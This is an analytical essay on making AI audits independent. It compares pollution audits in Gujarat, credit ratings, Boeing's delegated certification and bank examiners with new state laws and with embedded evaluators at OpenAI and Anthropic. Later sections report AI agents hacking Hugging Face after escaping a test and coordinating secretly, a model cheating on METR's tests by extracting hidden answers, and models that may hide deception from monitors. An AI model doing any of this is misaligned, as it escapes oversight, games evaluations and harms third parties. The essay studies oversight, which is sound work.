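- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand.

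Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

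About six months after the last audits, emissions were also lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator set penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system influence it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

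The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Reporting had already improved in the first year, when the rules specified no penalty for inaccuracy. In the model's terms, this suggests that lowering *B* did much of the work, although auditors may also have feared that the scheme would drop them. (That the engineers repeated 20% of readings, the same figure as the threshold in the invented example, is a coincidence.)

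Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. A higher fee without checks would give a dishonest auditor more profit. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss still can't measure anything if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. They estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

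### What carries over to AI

The finding from comparing the same firms under two systems is the most likely to hold for AI, because it concerns how people respond to incentives rather than how they measure smoke. The failure of Gujarat's old safeguards is also relevant, since auditors misreported more than a quarter of readings despite certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off.

Back-checks suit some audits better than others. An engineer can take another reading from the same chimney ten days later. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, probably in a day or two. If a company updates its chatbot every week, a back-check would require it to keep the exact version the first auditor tested. If the audited claim is that the company has no secret model, there is no measurement to repeat.

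Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Many are specialists, and a group that tests for biological risks can't replace one that tests whether a benefits tool treats claimants fairly. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a developer's systems surely take at least as long to learn.

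The factories cleaned up because accurate readings led to penalties. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so reforming the audit market there would give applicants more accurate reports, but not necessarily fairer tools.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that the agencies had no business reason to be strict. Strictness would have cost them market share immediately, while penalties for leniency would take about a decade to arrive and would never be large enough to threaten a firm's survival. In the model, the market share kept by being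 lenient is a large *B*, and the penalties are a small and distant *L*.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make it harder to believe that the agencies only made an honest mistake, even though few people expected house prices to fall across the whole United States. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that worked closer to the business, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. At least some of the agency's staff therefore had a better view of the risk.

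Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The study did not assign companies to agencies at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it fits the same pattern.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that addressed a narrow part of the problem by requiring banks to pay agencies upfront. An agency could then keep its fee even if the bank disliked the rating, but the bank could still hire a different agency next time.

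### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The people involved in Boeing's case knew the product extremely well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings.

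In its 2020 final report on the crashes, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

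These employees had better access than almost any outsider could get, but they fail most of the other tests. Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers, and they worked among the colleagues whose designs they approved. The FAA could overrule them only on matters that reached it.

The case doesn't show that outsiders would have caught the fault. The FAA delegates work partly because it can't employ enough specialists, and flying became much safer during the decades it did so. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept the arrangement but gave the FAA more control over who could serve and prohibited managers from interfering. These changes address appointment and some of the pressure, but the manufacturer still pays the salary.

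### The plan for licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in 2023, and Fathom has campaigned for a related plan. As Scholl summarises the shared idea, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether AI developers achieve them. Developers that join must get a certificate from one of these verifiers and in return gain partial protection from lawsuits. If a verifier fails to secure the outcomes, the government can revoke its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers impose penalties on developers, which Fathom's plan leaves out.

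The first argument for this plan is that governments struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues likewise want to avoid relying on government alone for skill and speed. The second argument is that competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests.

Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete to please developers. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that does more than the legal minimum loses clients to one that doesn't. The government could assign verifiers at random, but that would remove the competition for clients that was supposed to improve the tests.

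The threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from carelessness if the government could quickly tell good verifiers from bad ones, but it can't do this from accidents alone when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one's have a 4% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has an 82% chance. The government would have to test the verifiers' work directly, which raises the problem of who checks the auditors.

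Reputation might help too. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, and they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But they add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without supervision. Scholl makes a similar point about customers. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because her own building could burn, but the buyer of an AI system may not bear much of the harm it could do.

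The Gujarat experiment suggests a better reply. Its auditors received their plants at random and earned more if their readings were accurate, so they competed on accuracy rather than for clients. A government could likewise assign developers to verifiers at random and give more work, or higher fees, to verifiers whose results hold up when repeated. This would work only for claims that somebody can recheck, but it means that random assignment doesn't have to end competition. Scholl's objection is therefore strong against a market in which developers choose their verifiers, but much weaker against licensing in general.

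### What the Californian and Illinois laws require

California adopted part of the licensing plan in September 2026 with SB 813, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as coming from Fathom. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and to designate those that meet them. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the verifier's operations or conclusions. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when it writes its rules for suspending verifiers.

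The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. One version of the bill would have let a developer use certification as a defence in court, and a later one would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but it gives developers less reason to seek any certificate.

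Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. This makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes, he said. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that run tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent such testing.

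Her law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may carry out an audit of compliance with state law on AI without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules:

- Auditors may not check systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run.
- They may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
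- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- The team must together have the skills that the audit needs.

An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Without that ban, an auditor could write a generous report and apply for a job at the company days later. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards.

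Illinois went further in one respect by making audits compulsory under SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law applies to developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, they must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have demonstrated technical expertise. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. However, DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly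 giving a state body the right to see the full report.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company may choose a designated verifier, or none | The company may choose any registered auditor | The developer hires the auditor |
| Payment | Market rates, and never conditional on the result | A reasonable fee is allowed | No financial interest in the developer |
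| Access | No right to particular materials | The report must describe gaps in access | A right to all materials reasonably necessary |
| Publication | A yearly report to the state on methods and changes in funding | The report goes to the company | A summary and a redacted report |
| Next job | General rules on conflicts of interest | No job talks during the audit; a 12-month limit on former employees | A general requirement of independence |
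| Social ties | General rules on conflicts of interest | Covered if a relationship could reasonably impair independence | A general requirement of independence |

All three laws let the company choose its auditor, so an auditor can still lose the next contract for being strict. The Gujarat reform removed this dependence, which remained for credit rating agencies. The Illinois rule on access is the most valuable advance because it bars a developer from punishing a critical auditor by withholding documents from her successor.

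California may now go further. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to carry out both of its laws sooner. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the verifier criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. Newsom also convened four experts, including Hadfield, and released their recommendations on 18 November 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

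CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under this proposal, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also ask the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that AI companies would no longer hire them. Hadfield was on the panel, although assignment would remove the competition for clients that her original plan relied on. The panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so it seems to expect the companies to keep paying. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

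### Whether independence costs competence

People who know AI systems well have often worked for the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses the safety of computer systems, told NPR that auditors need expertise and that this probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they check. If he is right, a strict rule against past ties would exclude many of the best candidates.

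Ruling out auditors with past employment or social ties to the supplier can exclude people who understand the system, but changing who appoints them, pays them and controls publication has much less of this effect. A former engineer knows as much about a ranking system whether a public fund or the supplier pays her. The audit firms in Gujarat became more accurate with the same staff. In Griffin and Tang's study, the people further from the business judged better.

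Suppose the city has two candidates to audit its housing assistant. A former employee of the supplier would find 80% of the serious faults but report only 60% of those, because she hopes for more work from the supplier. An outsider would find 50% and report 95% of those. The city would learn of 48% of the faults from the former employee and 47.5% from the outsider. But if the city appointed and paid the former employee itself, and she then reported 90% of what she found, it would learn of 72%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured both rates for real AI auditors, but the example shows why an organisation should remove financial ties before it gives up expertise.

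When auditors have ties that can't be removed, they can be assigned to work that those ties affect less. California's 12-month rule excludes a former employee only from auditing work for which she had material responsibility, so she can still audit a competitor or an unrelated product. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary skills form consortia. In such a team, a former insider could explain how the ranking works, while a statistician with no ties to the supplier chooses the sample and writes the conclusion. The insider might still steer the others away from a fault, but she couldn't leave it out of the report by herself.

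### Cooling-off periods, rotation and pooled funding

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, before a company's employee may audit it and before an auditor may join the company. California kept only the rule for employees who become auditors. The rule for auditors who join the company matters because AI companies can offer salaries that a nonprofit can't match, so a future job there could be worth more to an individual auditor than the audit fee. But an auditor who works on the same company every year could never join it without a year's gap, and some good people would refuse to become auditors on those terms. A shorter ban, or one that applied only to the people who wrote the conclusions, would deter fewer of them.

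Rotation limits how much future business an auditor can protect by being lenient, and a new auditor may notice what the last one missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, since an auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to attract another. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress left it out of its reforms. Rotating too often also wastes knowledge, because a new team may spend months learning a developer's systems. A single term of perhaps four years, which the company can neither end early nor renew, would protect the auditor better than a yearly contract with a limit on renewals. The length is a guess, because the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years and did not compare terms.

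Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic, one of the companies that would contribute, has endorsed the idea. A pool keeps evaluators' pay from depending on their findings only if the companies don't decide who receives the money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an evaluator's report can threaten to stop paying, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The Gujarat pool had neither weakness, because the researchers raised the money and chose the auditors at random.

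More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing another remedy. They want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. If two groups examine the same AI system, each knows that the other may publish a fault it leaves out. In the model, this raises *p* without adding inspectors. The effect would be smaller if both groups feared losing access to the company's next system, and pooled funding cannot remove that fear while the company decides who gets access.

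## Evaluators placed inside the company they check

An embedded evaluator comes from outside the company but works inside it, with continuing access to its staff and systems. This is close to what the letter's signatories want. She can learn far more there than by testing a product from her own office. But she works among the people she checks, on equipment they lend her, and usually for only as long as they let her stay.

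### What tests of a finished model miss

Suppose the supplier of the housing assistant lets an auditor send the assistant test messages before each update. She could discover that it files reports of wet walls under routine damp, but not that the supplier had rewarded it for closing requests quickly, that engineers had been using a less restricted version for months, or that a manager had skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. These facts concern training, internal use and company practice, and may not be detectable in the product she tests.

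Internal use matters a great deal at AI companies, which run models that the public never sees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they can find out why a model misbehaved as well as what it did.

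METR encountered the limits of ordinary testing in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over a remote connection. It wanted to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

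OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR found reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI notices a model clumsily concealing its cheating, it would probably notice more dangerous behaviour too. I find this only partly convincing, since a monitor that catches clumsy cheating may miss careful deceit. METR makes a stronger point about future models. If one misbehaves less, training may have made it more honest or taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't tell which happened, because that "requires deep access to internal systems".

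A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access.

Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting a model that secretly works against its developer takes a different kind of expertise, which an outside group can build by examining several companies. It adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it would get some of this work, but its point about comparing companies is a good one, since a developer's own staff rarely see how a rival's model went wrong.

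Secrecy is a harder problem. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the developer wants to protect its systems and the evaluator her test questions. An embedded evaluator who runs her tests on a company laptop may reveal the questions to the company, which could then train its next model to pass the tests.

### When the company had to approve the report

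*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before they published. The contracts treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI offered all testers payment or free use of its models, though some declined. It says no payment depended on the results.

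METR worked under similar conditions in June 2026. Its note on GPT-5.6 Sol opens by warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that this team would check only for confidential material, and reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

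The approval may have done no harm in this case. But a reader would see much the same report if the evaluator had left something out because she expected the company to object. METR had already cautioned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work with AI companies was informal and that it had no guaranteed access.

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had somewhat more information: internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models, although Anthropic supplied the documents.

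### The promises of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack made outside evaluators a public issue. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing them into AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

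Seventeen days later, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- technical and operational controls on the models;
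- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing. A company could apparently satisfy the third layer with an evaluator it picked, on terms it wrote. Altman's promise was more demanding, because it concerned how much the evaluators could see. OpenAI announced its programme in November and linked it to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed that the announcement did not mention the September promise.

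Meanwhile, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open. The main dispute was hard to avoid because details of how a company trains a model can be both valuable to a rival and essential to judging the risk. On 14 October, METR published a proposal asking developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

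### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The comparison below relies mainly on Reuters, Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the systems that Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Each assessor gets selected models, data or records for its own task; none can read the internal messaging system, Slack |
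| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely to staff whom OpenAI has approved, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined cuts; METR can dispute them in public | OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
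| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
| Duration | No end date in Reuters' report | Apollo has four months; Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; METR starts with one training run |
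| Payment | METR takes no fee | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer every assessor payment, never conditional on results; METR takes no fee |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous in the table, but METR is the only evaluator in the third of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, much as METR did at OpenAI in June. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review, so SecureBio has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company.

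METR also depends on AI companies more than its policy on fees suggests. Donors fund it, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of its independence, but another offer could be worth far more to its owners than any assessment fee.

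### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow tasks and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

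The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic had offered METR broader terms a month earlier. METR had also asked OpenAI for more, proposing a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". In the first phase, METR will examine only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

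Narrow tasks have some advantages. Apollo has six people and four months to assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it in internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A team that concentrates on these four claims may reach firmer conclusions than one that examines the whole company. The third claim also concerns internal use, which no test of a finished product would cover. But Apollo could establish all four and still not know whether managers follow OpenAI's own safety rules. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check this, although it was one of the main reasons for embedding anyone.

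Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Some limits seem unavoidable, since no company would let strangers copy its most valuable model. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, which could teach readers a good deal.

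The rule about conversations is more troubling. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that her group skipped a safety test before a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, which is sensible because the engineer might be mistaken. But asking OpenAI to confirm the story reveals that someone told Apollo, and in a small group the company could easily guess who.

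### Three dismissals

Employees have recent reasons to worry that working with outside evaluators could put their jobs at risk. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the company's safety leadership. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."

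Mikita Balesni gave a similar account. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

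OpenAI disputes these accounts. In a post on X, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI as adding that the misconduct went beyond that. OpenAI has not publicly said what else they did.

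Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the secrets afterwards. But the effect on evaluators is the same either way. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may share, and with whom, would protect both the company and the engineer. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR, but that could fail in the same way if they came to doubt it was safe.

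The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Balesni still regards the November terms as a retreat. He says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised access, nobody had a good answer.

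### Six days and 1,200 agents

Access is of little use to an evaluator who can't read what she finds. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how serious this problem can become. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two of them were from METR and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice.

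OpenAI also set the evaluators' terms, asking them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report itself gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out much of an incident that lasted about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

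About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds per item. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time. They therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

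The investigators' report rates the judgement and reliability of AI agents as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details, were wrong or were overconfident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found the agents "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

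A tool that accepts the agents' explanations uncritically is worse than one that misses one important message in five at random. Random misses still leave a fair picture of the rest, but the uncritical tool will miss the messages in which the agents explained away their conduct most convincingly, and those may matter most.

Investigators can measure part of this problem by reading a random sample of the items the tool didn't flag. Suppose it flags 2,000 of 70,000 items as important, and the investigators read 400 of the other 68,000, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. If four of the 400 turn out to be important, the tool has probably missed about 680, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 1,700. The investigators can then judge whether to trust the tool's selection, but this check doesn't help with messages that deceive the human reader as well as the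 tool.

Despite these limits, the 91-page report was the most comprehensive account of the attack when it appeared, and it included details that OpenAI had not published, such as how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Six days of access were much better than none, but even six months would not have been enough for three people to read everything if the company's agents wrote faster than they could read.

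### What evaluators have published since

In another short exercise, between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of how the company monitors its agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but it had them accompanied on site, and the devices they used never left the building. Reuters reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

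OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed. Security may justify this, since a full list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But readers learned less about the cuts than they did with the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

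METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the better test of what deep access can produce. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the difference. Some members of METR's team disagreed with one another, and the report acknowledges the uncertainty.

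Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reasons, which were that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, increasing the risk that METR was worried about.

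His second reason is serious, but it means that the more important a finding about dangerous progress is, the stronger the case for hiding the evidence. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and Anthropic decided what METR could print. A second evaluator with the same access could check the redacted evidence without publishing it, which would reassure readers more than a longer public report full of gaps.

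The report is also weaker evidence of METR's independence than it may seem. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors would be pleased to hear that it was speeding up. Independence will be tested harder when an evaluator finds something that could stop a launch. McCandlish also stresses that this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it provides little evidence of how the new terms work in practice.

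### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to leave some important ones unread.

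The number of examiners matters less than where they look. In May 2012, the New York Times reported that two US agencies had about 110 staff inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank lost about $6 billion that year on trades by its chief investment office, where neither agency had stationed anyone. A team of six would benefit from choosing what it examines and changing its choices without notice.

Federal bank examiners differ from METR most in their legal power. US law lets them inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The examiners' agencies can also order a bank to change what it does. METR has only the access Anthropic grants it, and the only action it can take is to publish what it finds.

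Bank examiners, by contrast, usually can't publish. Their reports and ratings are confidential because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. They can accept this because their agency can act on unpublished findings. An embedded evaluator has no such agency, and her only influence comes from publishing, so each redaction reduces it. The terms on publication therefore matter more for METR than for a bank examiner.

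US agencies also try to keep examiners from growing too close to a bank. They rotate the leaders of large-bank teams, typically after about five years, and the law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before working for a bank they examined. METR's staff could rotate too, but few people have the skills to replace them.

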